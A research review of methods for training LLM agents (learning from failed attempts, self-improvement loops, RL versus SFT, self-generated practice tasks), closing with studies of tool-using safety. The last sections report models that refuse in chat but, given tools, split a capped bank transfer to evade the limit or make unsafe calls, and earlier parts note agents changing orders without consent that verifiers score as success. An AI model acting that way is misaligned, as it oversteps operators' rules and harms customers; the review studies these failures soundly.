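Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, found a specific skill that an agent failed to learn by training on its own successes. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GPT-4's successful demonstrations, which covered only about 35% of WebShop's training tasks, and then on the agent's own successes over repeated rounds. The agent still could not solve roughly half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed.

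In many of these tasks, the agent didn't use "Next", which opens another page of search results, or "Back", which returns to the search. For example, if a customer wanted a white T-shirt for under \$40 and every product on the first page cost more, the agent would choose one of them anyway. GPT-4 had tried "Next" in 16.8% of tasks, but it often failed for some other reason, and the filter discarded the whole attempt.

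To recover the useful steps from GPT-4's failed attempts, Lan and colleagues stopped each attempt at five evenly spaced points and had the agent continue from each one. If the agent failed from the start of the task but succeeded from a later point, GPT-4's steps up to that point had probably helped. The researchers added those steps and the agent's successful continuation to the training data.

If the agent succeeded from one point in these tests and failed from the next, GPT-4 had probably made a mistake in between. The researchers then looked for a successful attempt that passed through the second point and trained the agent only on the steps after that point. This gave the agent an example of recovery without teaching it the mistake. They kept at most one solution for each starting point, preferring those with fewer of GPT-4's steps.

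| Agent | WebShop tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on all of GPT-4's attempts | 37.2% |
| Trained on GPT-4's successes | 46.4% |
| Rejection sampling, six attempts per task in each round | 53.6% |
| Useful steps from GPT-4's failures added | 58.4% |
| Useful steps from GPT-3.5's attempts added as well | 62.0% |

In the paper's main comparison, the best agent scored 62% against 53.6%, but it also had the GPT-3.5 data and nearly twice as many practice attempts. With the same GPT-4 data and number of attempts, the gain was 4.8 points. The gain was 5.4 points on a smaller set of WebShop tasks and 6 points in the SciWorld laboratory, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

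The method requires an environment that can restart from any point in an earlier attempt. A developer can build this into a simulated shop, but live websites usually don't support it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) recovers usable steps from failed attempts without running anything again. In the programming trajectories the researchers used, 61% of attempts had failed. A language model labelled each step of 5,000 failed attempts, and the researchers excluded the harmful steps from the training loss, as *AgentRefine* did with errors.

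A 32B model trained on 5,000 successes solved 30.9% of test tasks. Adding the failed attempts lowered this to 28.5%, but adding them with harmful steps excluded raised it to 32.2%, a small but statistically significant improvement over successes alone. Pass@7, the share of tasks solved in at least one of seven attempts, was 45.8% with or without the remaining steps from failed attempts, so these steps made the agent more reliable without noticeably widening the range of tasks it could solve.

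The language model also labelled steps poorly, finding only 28% of the harmful steps in a check against human labels. When Slinko and colleagues used its labels to exclude steps from the successful attempts as well as the failed ones, the score fell to 29.4%. A developer whose model is a weak judge of individual steps may do better to use it only on failed attempts.

### Repeated rounds

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied what happens when the loop continues. They call the gradual loss of solutions to hard problems "tail narrowing", after the tails of a bell curve. In their illustration, the original distribution has variance $\sigma^2$, and biased sampling draws from a narrower curve with variance $\lambda\sigma^2$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If every round has the same bias, the variance after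 $t$ rounds is

$$\lambda^t\sigma^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, the variance falls to 41% of its original value after four rounds. The share of outputs more than two original standard deviations from the mean falls from 4.6% to 0.2%, so rare outputs can almost vanish while typical ones change little. The formula doesn't include a way to calculate $\lambda$ from an agent's success rates, so it can't predict how quickly a particular agent will lose a particular behaviour.

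Ding and colleagues' experiments used mathematics problems and models that are now old. In each round, a model answered every training question eight times, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the correct answers. Most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. These correct answers covered fewer hard problems than the original dataset, and the solutions were shorter. Performance improved when the researchers supplied a correct solution to every question the model had failed, which suggests that the missing solutions had been one limit on performance.

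Their remedy was to give the model help with questions it answered correctly less than half the time. They tried showing it the final answer, a full solution or the first steps of one, and also had a stronger model comment on its mistakes. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

| Training data | Answers sampled | Training questions solved | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | – | – | 37.3% |
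| Own successes, eight attempts | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 128 more attempts at hard questions | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Final answer shown | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Full solution shown | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Comments from a stronger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| First steps shown | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Showing the model the first steps of a solution gave the best accuracy and used about a quarter as many samples as the 128-attempt method. It solved fewer training questions than the other kinds of help, so accuracy didn't depend only on how many questions were solved. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown the full solution sometimes skipped reasoning steps. Data produced this way covered almost every question but included poorer examples of how to solve them.

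Later work found the same pattern in models that reason about images. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) started with a dataset balanced across five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the self-generated data, and the hardest was nearly absent. By the fifth round of self-improvement, the answers to the hardest questions had become 56.5% shorter and were the shortest of all. Taking 16 samples per question instead of four raised accuracy by 3.9 points in the first round but lowered it by 0.4 points in the fifth.

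Guo and colleagues compared several ways to rebalance the data for one of their models, with eight attempts per question. Ordinary self-improvement gave an average score of 41.0. Keeping at most four correct answers per question raised this to 41.8, and making more attempts at questions with low success rates raised it to 42.5. Repeating the correct answers to hard questions gave the highest score, 42.8. The differences are small, but a developer could try repetition first because it requires no new attempts.

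Other projects adjust the number of attempts to the difficulty of the task. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), math problems get two attempts, then ten, then 100 if they remain difficult. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, makes fewer attempts at tasks the agent already solves reliably and more at those where its results vary. This takes less computation than making many attempts at every task, but it still depends on the agent succeeding occasionally. For impossible tasks, EvoCUA's training examples keep only the reasoning and the final report of failure. In the shop, such examples could teach the agent to decline an impossible exchange, but not which records to check first.

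### Two measures of what a model can produce

All these methods work better if the model already gives good responses some of the time. Two theoretical papers measure this as the model's own coverage.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a model that improves without a verifier. In one version, the model generates several responses to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. They call this kind of training sharpening, because it concentrates the model's probability on responses it already favours. How much sampling it takes depends on the coverage coefficient,

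$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^*(x)$ is the model's most likely complete response, and $\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)$ is the probability of that response. The fraction is the average number of samples needed to see the response once, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over prompts. If the most likely response has a probability of 50% for half the prompts and 1% for the others, the coefficient is $(2+100)/2=51$. Long responses can make the coefficient much larger. A response of 40 choices, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 1.5% and takes about 68 samples to appear on average.

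Their first theorem shows that if a method can only sample responses and look up their probabilities, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient. Another theorem shows that fine-tuning on the most likely sample can succeed with about that many samples, as long as the trained model can reproduce the distribution of the selected responses. RL that deliberately explores can avoid the dependence on the coefficient, but the proof requires the most likely response to be clearly more probable than the next one and the set of possible models to have a structure that makes exploration efficient.

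None of the theorems requires the most likely response to be correct. If the shop's agent usually changes an order without asking for consent, sharpening could make it do so every time. Huang and colleagues didn't test agents, but their experiments suggest that a model's most likely answers are often better than its other answers. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on its most likely answers improved accuracy on difficult mathematics by 19%, relative to the original model choosing the most likely next token at each step. On school mathematics, the gain was only 2%, and selecting from more samples sometimes made results worse because very short answers tended to have high probabilities.

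The coverage profile in *The Coverage Principle* instead compares the model with a reference, such as the process that produced the training data. Chen and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the reference and $\hat\pi$ is the model. This is the share of the reference's responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to give, so a lower value is better.

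Suppose a customer wants a bottle that is sold out. A skilled employee offers another colour 40% of the time and a place on the waiting list 60% of the time. The agent offers another colour 20% of the time and the waiting list 1% of the time. The employee is therefore twice as likely as the agent to offer another colour and 60 times as likely to offer the waiting list. The profile is 0.6 at $N=10$, because only the waiting list has a ratio above 10 and the employee offers it 60% of the time. It is 0 at $N=100$, because neither ratio is above 100.

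Chen and colleagues prove that if a model makes on the order of $N$ attempts and a verifier picks the best, its success rate falls short of the reference's by at most roughly the profile's value at $N$. They also prove that next-token prediction produces a model with a good profile as the training set grows, and that the general bound does not explicitly depend on response length.

This second result requires that some candidate model match the training data's distribution exactly, and that training find the model that best fits the data. The data must also contain good responses to the tasks of interest. If no training conversation includes a customer who withdraws her consent, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will respond well to one.

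Developers usually can't calculate the coverage profile, because they don't know how likely the process behind their data was to produce each response, unless that process is a teacher model with known probabilities. They can still measure pass@k on held-out tasks, which may reveal a loss of coverage that the training loss doesn't show. In an experiment with graph puzzles, the model's overall match to the data kept improving while its coverage profile sometimes got worse. A developer choosing a checkpoint to generate the next round of attempts should therefore compare checkpoints on pass@k as well as loss.

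### Does RL add abilities?

Each round of rejection sampling trains the agent only on solutions it has already found, although the fine-tuned agent may then find others, as it did in WebShop. Researchers disagree about whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this by giving the original model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem. If RL adds no new abilities, the original model should catch up as the number of attempts increases.

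Reinforcement learning (RL) often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but rarely lets it solve new ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which the original models outscored the RL-trained models when both had hundreds of attempts, and could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained models solved. Part of the gain from RL came from finishing within the limit on response length, which can look like a new ability if the evaluation counts unfinished answers as wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test with 64 attempts per problem, in which the original model solved 20 of 30 problems and the RL-trained model solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer training run as a result, but they caution that a different RL method might have worked.

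RL could even make a model lose solutions. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, analyse a simplified setting in which solving a problem means following a path through a tree, and some problems have only rare correct paths. They prove that rejection-sampling fine-tuning and several common RL methods, if run for long enough, drive the probability of those paths towards zero. Leaving out easy problems, or penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, helps preserve them. The proof assumes that paths the original model favours are correct for proportionally more problems, which puts rare paths at a disadvantage. Bu and colleagues don't claim that the result applies directly to large models.

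In other studies, RL does more than make existing abilities more reliable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial reasoning task to control what the model learned in pretraining. On the two hardest groups of problems, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it could solve some in 16. It had learned to combine simple steps it already knew into complete solutions. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained with RL did better with two attempts than the original model did with 16, and also answered some previously unsolved questions.

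A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to solve the problem. If its success rate is 1%, it has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts and a 53% chance of failing all 64. The agents in KARL could therefore have become better at something they already did, but very rarely. The artificial task provides better evidence of a new ability, because a model with a 1% success rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 1,024 attempts. However, that task is much simpler than an agent's work.

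The effect of RL also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. This suggests that SFT can remove some of the variety that RL would otherwise build on.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings by distinguishing individual skills from the ability to combine them. A shop agent might know how to read an error message and how to search for an item number, but never do one after the other. RL could teach the combination, especially if the agent gets partial credit or starts from a half-finished attempt. If the agent can't interpret the error message at all, a demonstration will probably help more than another thousand attempts.

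### A test with a search tool

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, examined the dispute in an agent that uses a tool. An agent can fail because it has too few attempts or because it can't take enough steps in each, so they defined PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each allows at most $T$ rounds of tool use. If an agent succeeds in $c_T$ of $n$ recorded attempts at that limit, the estimate is

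$$\text{PASS@}(k,T)=1-\frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ recorded ones all fail. For example, with two successes in 64 attempts, PASS@(8,T) is about 24%.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B with a tool that searched ten paragraphs for each question. Comparison questions require two separate searches. Bridge questions require searches in sequence. For example, the agent must find the director's name before it can answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO on 200 questions and another with SFT on one scripted solution to each of the same questions. As a check, they also tested both copies on mathematics without a tool, which neither had been trained on.

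| Test questions | Attempts | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 42.5% | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| Comparison | 1 | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Comparison | 64 | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| Bridge | 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| Bridge | 4 | 53.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| Bridge | 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

The search questions allowed up to five rounds of tool use. On bridge questions, the original model was slightly ahead with one attempt, but the RL-trained agent was 4 points ahead with 64. This is the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. With 64 attempts, the RL-trained agent solved five bridge questions that the original model didn't and failed one that the original model solved. The SFT agent solved three new ones and failed seven that the original model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could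 do and SFT reduced it.

The evidence for expansion is weak. There were only 100 questions of each kind, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22% of the time. The SFT agent solved five more mathematics problems than the original model, though its training had nothing to do with mathematics, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. An earlier checkpoint of the RL-trained agent solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the original model. The evidence that RL and SFT differ is stronger. RL solved nine bridge questions that SFT didn't, and SFT solved one that RL didn't. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

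SFT may have done worse because copying one scripted solution per question replaced many of the model's own approaches. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the original model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the RL-trained agent 46 and the SFT agent 15. Zhai and colleagues didn't test rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which may not have the same effect because it trains on the agent's own solutions and can include several for each task.

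They also think RL improved the agent by making it more likely to choose existing strategies that led to correct answers, rather than by teaching it new ones. They say most of the change was in how the agent reasoned about the search results. Neither the RL-trained agent nor the original model benefited much from more than two rounds of searching. The study used one small model with one tool and didn't test other sampling temperatures, which control how varied the attempts are.

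For the shop, success on the first attempt may matter more than at least one success in 64 attempts. A customer asking for an exchange won't wait while the agent tries dozens of times, and some mistakes would change her order. An agent that solves more tasks given 64 attempts but fewer on the first would serve her worse, although it could be better for generating the next round of training data in a simulated shop.

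## Letting the agent generate its own practice tasks

A fixed set of practice tasks becomes less useful as the agent improves, because more of the tasks become too easy to teach it anything. A developer can instead have a language model write new tasks during training, based on how the agent did on earlier ones. Researchers call the model that writes the tasks the proposer and the model that attempts them the solver, though one model can do both.

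### One round of the loop

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for tool calling, starting from small models and no existing tasks. Each round has five steps:

1. A program picks a subject, a type of conversation, the number of available tools and the number of calls needed, using frequencies that the developer has set.
2. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call.
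3. The program checks that the call uses a listed tool, fills in the required arguments and takes their values from the request. The solver then attempts the task eight times.
4. RL rewards the proposer for valid tasks that the solver completes in 25% to 75% of its attempts.
5. The trained proposer writes 10,000 tasks, filters keep 2,000, and the solver trains on those with RL.

The reward for difficulty falls gradually outside the target range. It is 1 for a task that the solver completes two to six times out of eight, 0.58 for seven times, and 0.11 for all eight. A task that the solver never completes gets no reward, because it may be impossible.

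Three rounds of Tool-R0 raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tool-calling tests from 24.9% to 47.3%. (The paper reports 47.8%, but its five scores average 47.3%.) Training the same model on the best of four published datasets instead gave an average of 46.1%. Tool-R0 scored higher than that dataset on four of the five tests, two of them by less than a point, and 11.4 points lower on the fifth. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only about 4.5 points from Tool-R0.

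In Tool-R0, the 1.5B model reached only 41.7% when the proposer did not learn from the solver's results. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) likewise found that a fixed proposer brought limited gains for search agents and lowered some scores. The Tool-R0 model scored even lower, 30.4%, when the proposer and solver shared one set of parameters.

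### Why the proposals converge

Rewarding medium difficulty makes sense because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of a reward of 0 or 1 is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. But the reward for medium difficulty depends only on how hard a task is, not on what it is about.

Suppose the shop's proposer writes a request on which the agent confuses two similar bottles about half the time. The proposer can then write the same request about lamps and mugs, and earn the full reward each time. A request from a customer who changes her mind might teach the agent more, but it earns little if the agent nearly always succeeds, and nothing if it always fails. RL therefore leads the proposer to reuse the successful template and write fewer alternatives. Once the agent can tell two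 bottles apart, adding a third may be enough to restore the reward.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured this narrowing in R-Zero, a published loop for mathematics. Mishra sorted about 12,500 existing questions into 128 clusters by meaning, then counted how many of those clusters the proposer's questions fell into. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters, and those of R-Zero's trained proposer fell into 65. One cluster held 951 of the trained proposer's questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

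Mishra's remedy, Prism, multiplies the difficulty reward by

$$1+5e^{-n_c/\bar n},$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the cluster and $\bar n$ is the average count across clusters. The multiplier is 6 for an unvisited cluster, 2.8 for an average one and 1.03 for one with five times the average. Because it multiplies the difficulty reward, a question that is far too hard still earns nothing, however unusual it is. Prism's proposer reached 107 clusters.

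There is weaker evidence that this improved the solver. On a test of 500 mathematics questions, the score rose from 79.6% to 81.0%, but two of the three other multiplier strengths that Mishra tried gave scores below R-Zero's.

### Two illusions of variety

R-Zero already penalises similar wording within each batch of questions. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the questions can avoid this penalty and still be repetitive.

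- **Local diversity illusion.** The questions in one batch differ from one another but repeat questions from earlier rounds. The shop's proposer could alternate between bottles and lamps for ever.
- **Surface diversity illusion.** The wording differs but the skill is the same. In one example, three questions ask for the smallest $n$ such that $n$, $n+1$ and $n+2$ are divisible by three given numbers, and only the numbers change.

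To counter the surface illusion, Li and colleagues have a language model turn each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variable names. They then compare the programs instead of the questions. To counter the local illusion, they store the results from every round and subtract a penalty from the proposer's reward:

$$\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-0.5)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,\bar m-0.25).$$

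Here $m$ is the new question's similarity to the closest earlier question, and $\bar m$ is its average similarity to all earlier questions. If $m=0.9$ and $\bar m=0.35$, the penalty is 0.25, which cuts the maximum difficulty reward from 0.5 to 0.25. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them.

With a 4B model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1% after three rounds, then fell to 42.9% after five, close to the untrained model's 42.6%. R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds, when its average was 52.6%. That average was 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5% without the comparison of skills.

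GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed 71% of R-Zero's new questions as duplicates of earlier ones at first and 84% later. For R-Diverse, the share fell from 59% to 53%. GPT-4o was told to count any two problems that need the same technique as duplicates, so the trends are more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Blocking words at random

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the proposer can write without changing the reward. For each batch, a program blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens (words and parts of words) in the model's vocabulary, except those needed for formatting. Because the blocked tokens change with each batch, the proposer can't rely on one fixed template, though it can work around any particular missing word.

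The questions were measured for variety in wording, meaning and the amount of learnable structure. Most of the loss of variety in R-Zero's questions happened between the first and second rounds, when the questions also became much too easy. The measure of similar wording hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the loss.

Blocking 25% of tokens raised an 8B solver's average on six benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.8%, over three runs. It also nearly tripled the number of suitably difficult questions, so more usable data may explain some of the gain. For a 4B model, blocking 25% lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%. The method also hurt performance when an 8B proposer generated questions for a 4B solver.

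| Method | How it measures variety | What it changes | Average mathematics score compared with R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | Spread over 128 clusters of meaning | Higher reward for rare clusters | 4B: 52.5 against 49.9 |
| R-Diverse | Similarity of the programs that solve the questions | Penalty for repeating this round or earlier ones | 4B: 52.6 against R-Zero's best of 49.1 |
| Vocabulary dropout | Wording, meaning and learnable structure | Random tokens blocked | 4B: 39.3 against 38.3; 8B: 43.8 against 39.4 |

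The studies used different benchmarks and settings, so the table can't show which remedy is best.

### What carries over to tools

All three studies trained models on mathematics, but the pressure towards templates should also exist in tool use, because the difficulty reward works the same way. Acikgoz and colleagues expected this, so their program chooses the subject and the number of tools before the proposer writes anything. For the shop, the developer could use the plan of what customers will ask for to set how often each choice comes up. The proposer could still reuse one template within each subject.

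Measuring skill is harder. Li and colleagues warn that their method may not suit tasks that are difficult to express as a program. The shop's developer could compare sequences of tool calls. This would correctly match a bottle exchange with a lamp exchange, but it would also match a customer who gives every detail at once with one who answers only after three questions. *SearchMaster* (2026) describes a similar problem with search agents, whose generated questions may appear to need several searches when they don't.

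R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer to a mathematics problem as the correct one. Tool tasks have one advantage over such problems, because a program can run a proposed shop task and inspect the result before the task enters training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a check matters by having a model propose Python programs and predict their output. The check admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

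With the check, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% in all four set-ups, including those that rewarded the solver for matching the real output. The proposer had filled the training set with programs whose output changed from run to run, so the solver learned little even when rewarded for matching the real output. In a small artificial language where outputs never varied, a solver trained without the check but rewarded for true answers stayed near its starting accuracy.

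The shop's developer could do the same by running each proposed solution on two fresh copies of the database and comparing the records. This would catch unstable tasks, but not a solution that breaks the shop's policy the same way both times.

### Turning failures into new tasks

The proposer can tell from a success rate that a task is hard, but not what went wrong. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several tool-use methods that build new tasks from failed attempts instead. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for τ²-bench's shop, using training customers and orders that don't appear in the test.

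The agent attempts each training task eight times. After every 12 batches of 16 tasks, a language model called the Controller reads a sample of failed attempts, along with the correct actions, and looks for recurring mistakes. It also reads successful attempts and a history of earlier rounds, so it can stop targeting mistakes the agent no longer makes. For example, if the agent keeps choosing the wrong version of a product, the Controller prompts the proposer to write requests involving similar products.

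As in *Trajectory2Task*, the proposer first finds a working sequence of tool calls and then writes a customer's request to fit it. Each analysis adds at most ten tasks to the original training set, and the agent continues training on the combined set with GRPO. Its reward comes from the benchmark's usual check of records and replies, with deductions for faults such as repeating a call or changing an order before identifying the customer.

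Wang and colleagues compared this with RL on a fixed set of varied shop tasks, using a 4B model. The columns give the chance that every one of one, two or three attempts at a task succeeds:

| Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.4% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| RL on fixed tasks | 69.0% | 55.6% | 47.4% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |

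After SFT on 2,872 shop trajectories, the model scored 74.3%. From that starting point, RL on the fixed tasks lowered the score to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. In early failures, the model often skipped an action, such as calculating a price difference. Later failures included changing an order without asking for confirmation.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model in one shop. SENTINEL also differs from the comparison in two ways, because its tasks are new and they target the model's failures. Training on the same number of new tasks, chosen without regard to those failures, would separate the two effects.

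It is also unclear how new the tasks are. The main text describes finding a new sequence of tool calls, but the prompt in the appendix keeps the correct actions from the failed task and changes only the customer's side. Rewriting the request this way can make the right bottle harder to identify, but the agent still needs to take only the actions that the original task required.

### Bringing back old tasks

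A developer without a reliable task generator can reuse existing tasks. *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model to label each failure, then finds earlier tasks with similar failures and returns them to training. Eleven labels were enough for ALFWorld. When the agent took the wrong apple from the fridge in one household task, the model labelled the failure as confusing two objects. That label can connect the task to others that look unrelated, such as one where the agent chooses the wrong mug.

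Role-Agent also rewards the agent for predicting what it will observe after an action. The researchers removed each part in turn from a 1.5B agent and compared the results with GiGPO, the RL method on which they built:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Role-Agent without task retrieval | 87.5% | 66.9% |
| Role-Agent without the prediction reward | 88.0% | 68.3% |
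| Role-Agent | 90.9% | 71.9% |

Retrieval added 3.4 points in ALFWorld and 5 in WebShop. The comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed, because returning failed tasks at random might also have helped. Role-Agent gives more weight to situations that are rare in the existing tasks, but it can't add situations that none of those tasks contain.

### Failures the loop never finds

A mistake leads to new practice only if the situation comes up in training, the agent gets it wrong and the verifier marks the attempt as a failure. Over $n$ attempts, the expected number of usable failures is

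$$n\,r\,f\,d,$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that contain the situation, $f$ is how often the agent fails in it and $d$ is the share of those failures that the verifier detects.

SENTINEL's agent makes 12 × 16 × 8 = 1,536 attempts between analyses. If a customer withdraws consent in one in 500 attempts and the agent mishandles half of these cases, we would expect about 1.5 failures. The Controller could easily miss them when it searches a sample for recurring patterns. If the verifier never detects the mistake, $d$ is zero and more practice won't help.

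A missing confirmation is a likely example, because the database check doesn't cover it. SENTINEL's extra deduction covers identifying the customer but not obtaining her consent. The missing confirmations that the Controller did find presumably came from attempts that had failed for another reason. An attempt that skipped only the confirmation would count as a success, and the Controller could treat it as evidence that the agent had mastered the task. Rejection sampling has a similar bias, but this loop would also steer new tasks away from the problem.

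The rules for valid tasks can create gaps too. Tool-R0's proposer loses some reward when a value in the correct tool call doesn't appear in the user's request. This discourages invented order numbers, but it also discourages tasks in which the agent has to look the number up. The proposer also has little reason to write tasks the agent can't yet do at all, because a task can earn the difficulty reward only if the agent succeeds at least once.

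### Bringing in material from outside

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a closed loop is limited by the information already in the system. It recommends having the proposer seek out new material, such as documents, working tools or examples written by people.

Mishra's comparison includes SPICE, whose proposer writes questions from retrieved documents, and R-Few, whose proposer sees a small pool of human-labelled examples. On the seven mathematics benchmarks, SPICE averages 50.6%, the better version of R-Few 49.1%, and R-Zero 49.9%. Mishra took the SPICE and R-Few scores from their own papers, so differences this small don't establish that either the documents or the examples help. Mathematics may also be a poor test of whether outside material helps, since a model can write valid equations without it but needs it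 for facts such as a real shop's returns policy.

The evidence is clearer that human examples widen the range of proposals. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 requests with and without examples from a pool of 175. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of request. The best model without examples scored 12.0, the pool itself 20.0, and requests generated by drawing on the whole pool 29.1. Starting from a single example produced less variety. The examples also skewed the new requests towards their own subjects, and Yu and colleagues warn that a self-play loop can amplify the biases of its starting examples. They didn't test whether the more varied requests trained a better solver.

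Real tools can supply details that the proposer wouldn't think of, such as an undocumented error message or a record with a missing field. *DIVE* used working tools for this, and *Agent-World* built its environments from data found on the web. For search agents, SearchMaster contrasts Search Self-Play, where the proposer starts from a fixed set of answers, with Dr. Zero, where the proposer searches freely before writing a question.

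For the shop, policy documents could add rules that the existing tasks never use, and the real order system could add unusual records. Neither is likely to show how a customer withdraws her consent, so examples of this would have to come from real conversations or from staff who have dealt with such customers. Wang and colleagues suggest combining SENTINEL with a few hand-designed stress tests. The developer could reserve some of each round's new tasks for these tests, whether or not the agent has failed at anything similar. The developer could also write a separate check for each test, because the database comparison would pass an agent that ignored the customer's "no".

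## Covering safe conduct when the agent can act

If someone asks a model in a chat whether a shop may change an order after the customer has withdrawn her consent, it will probably say no, but the same model may still make the change once it has the tool to do so. Developers have mostly used conversations to teach models to refuse harmful requests and respect people's wishes, so a model's training data can contain thousands of good answers about consent and no example of a model respecting it while using a tool.

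### The same rules with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open models in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at \$1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around it. The models received the same requests and rules both without tools and with a tool that made transfers. In one example, a model without the tool refused to move \$2,000, citing the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of \$1,000.

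The table shows how often each model attempted or made a forbidden transfer when it had the tool.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, none of Llama's answers broke the rules. The paper's abstract reports the same for Mistral, but the results show that Mistral broke them in 2% of answers to claims of authority and 18% of answers to arithmetic and emergency requests. Some of Mistral's forbidden transfers may therefore come from misunderstanding the rules. The comparison also favours the chat version, where a model may refuse partly because it has no transfer tool. Even so, Llama's results are hard to explain as ignorance of the cap.

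### Refusals that don't carry over

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both in chat and with tools. Fixed rules classed a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected patient data or left out a required approval. The first column below shows how many requests each model refused in chat. The other columns show the share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools, first overall and then with each of three kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

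| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

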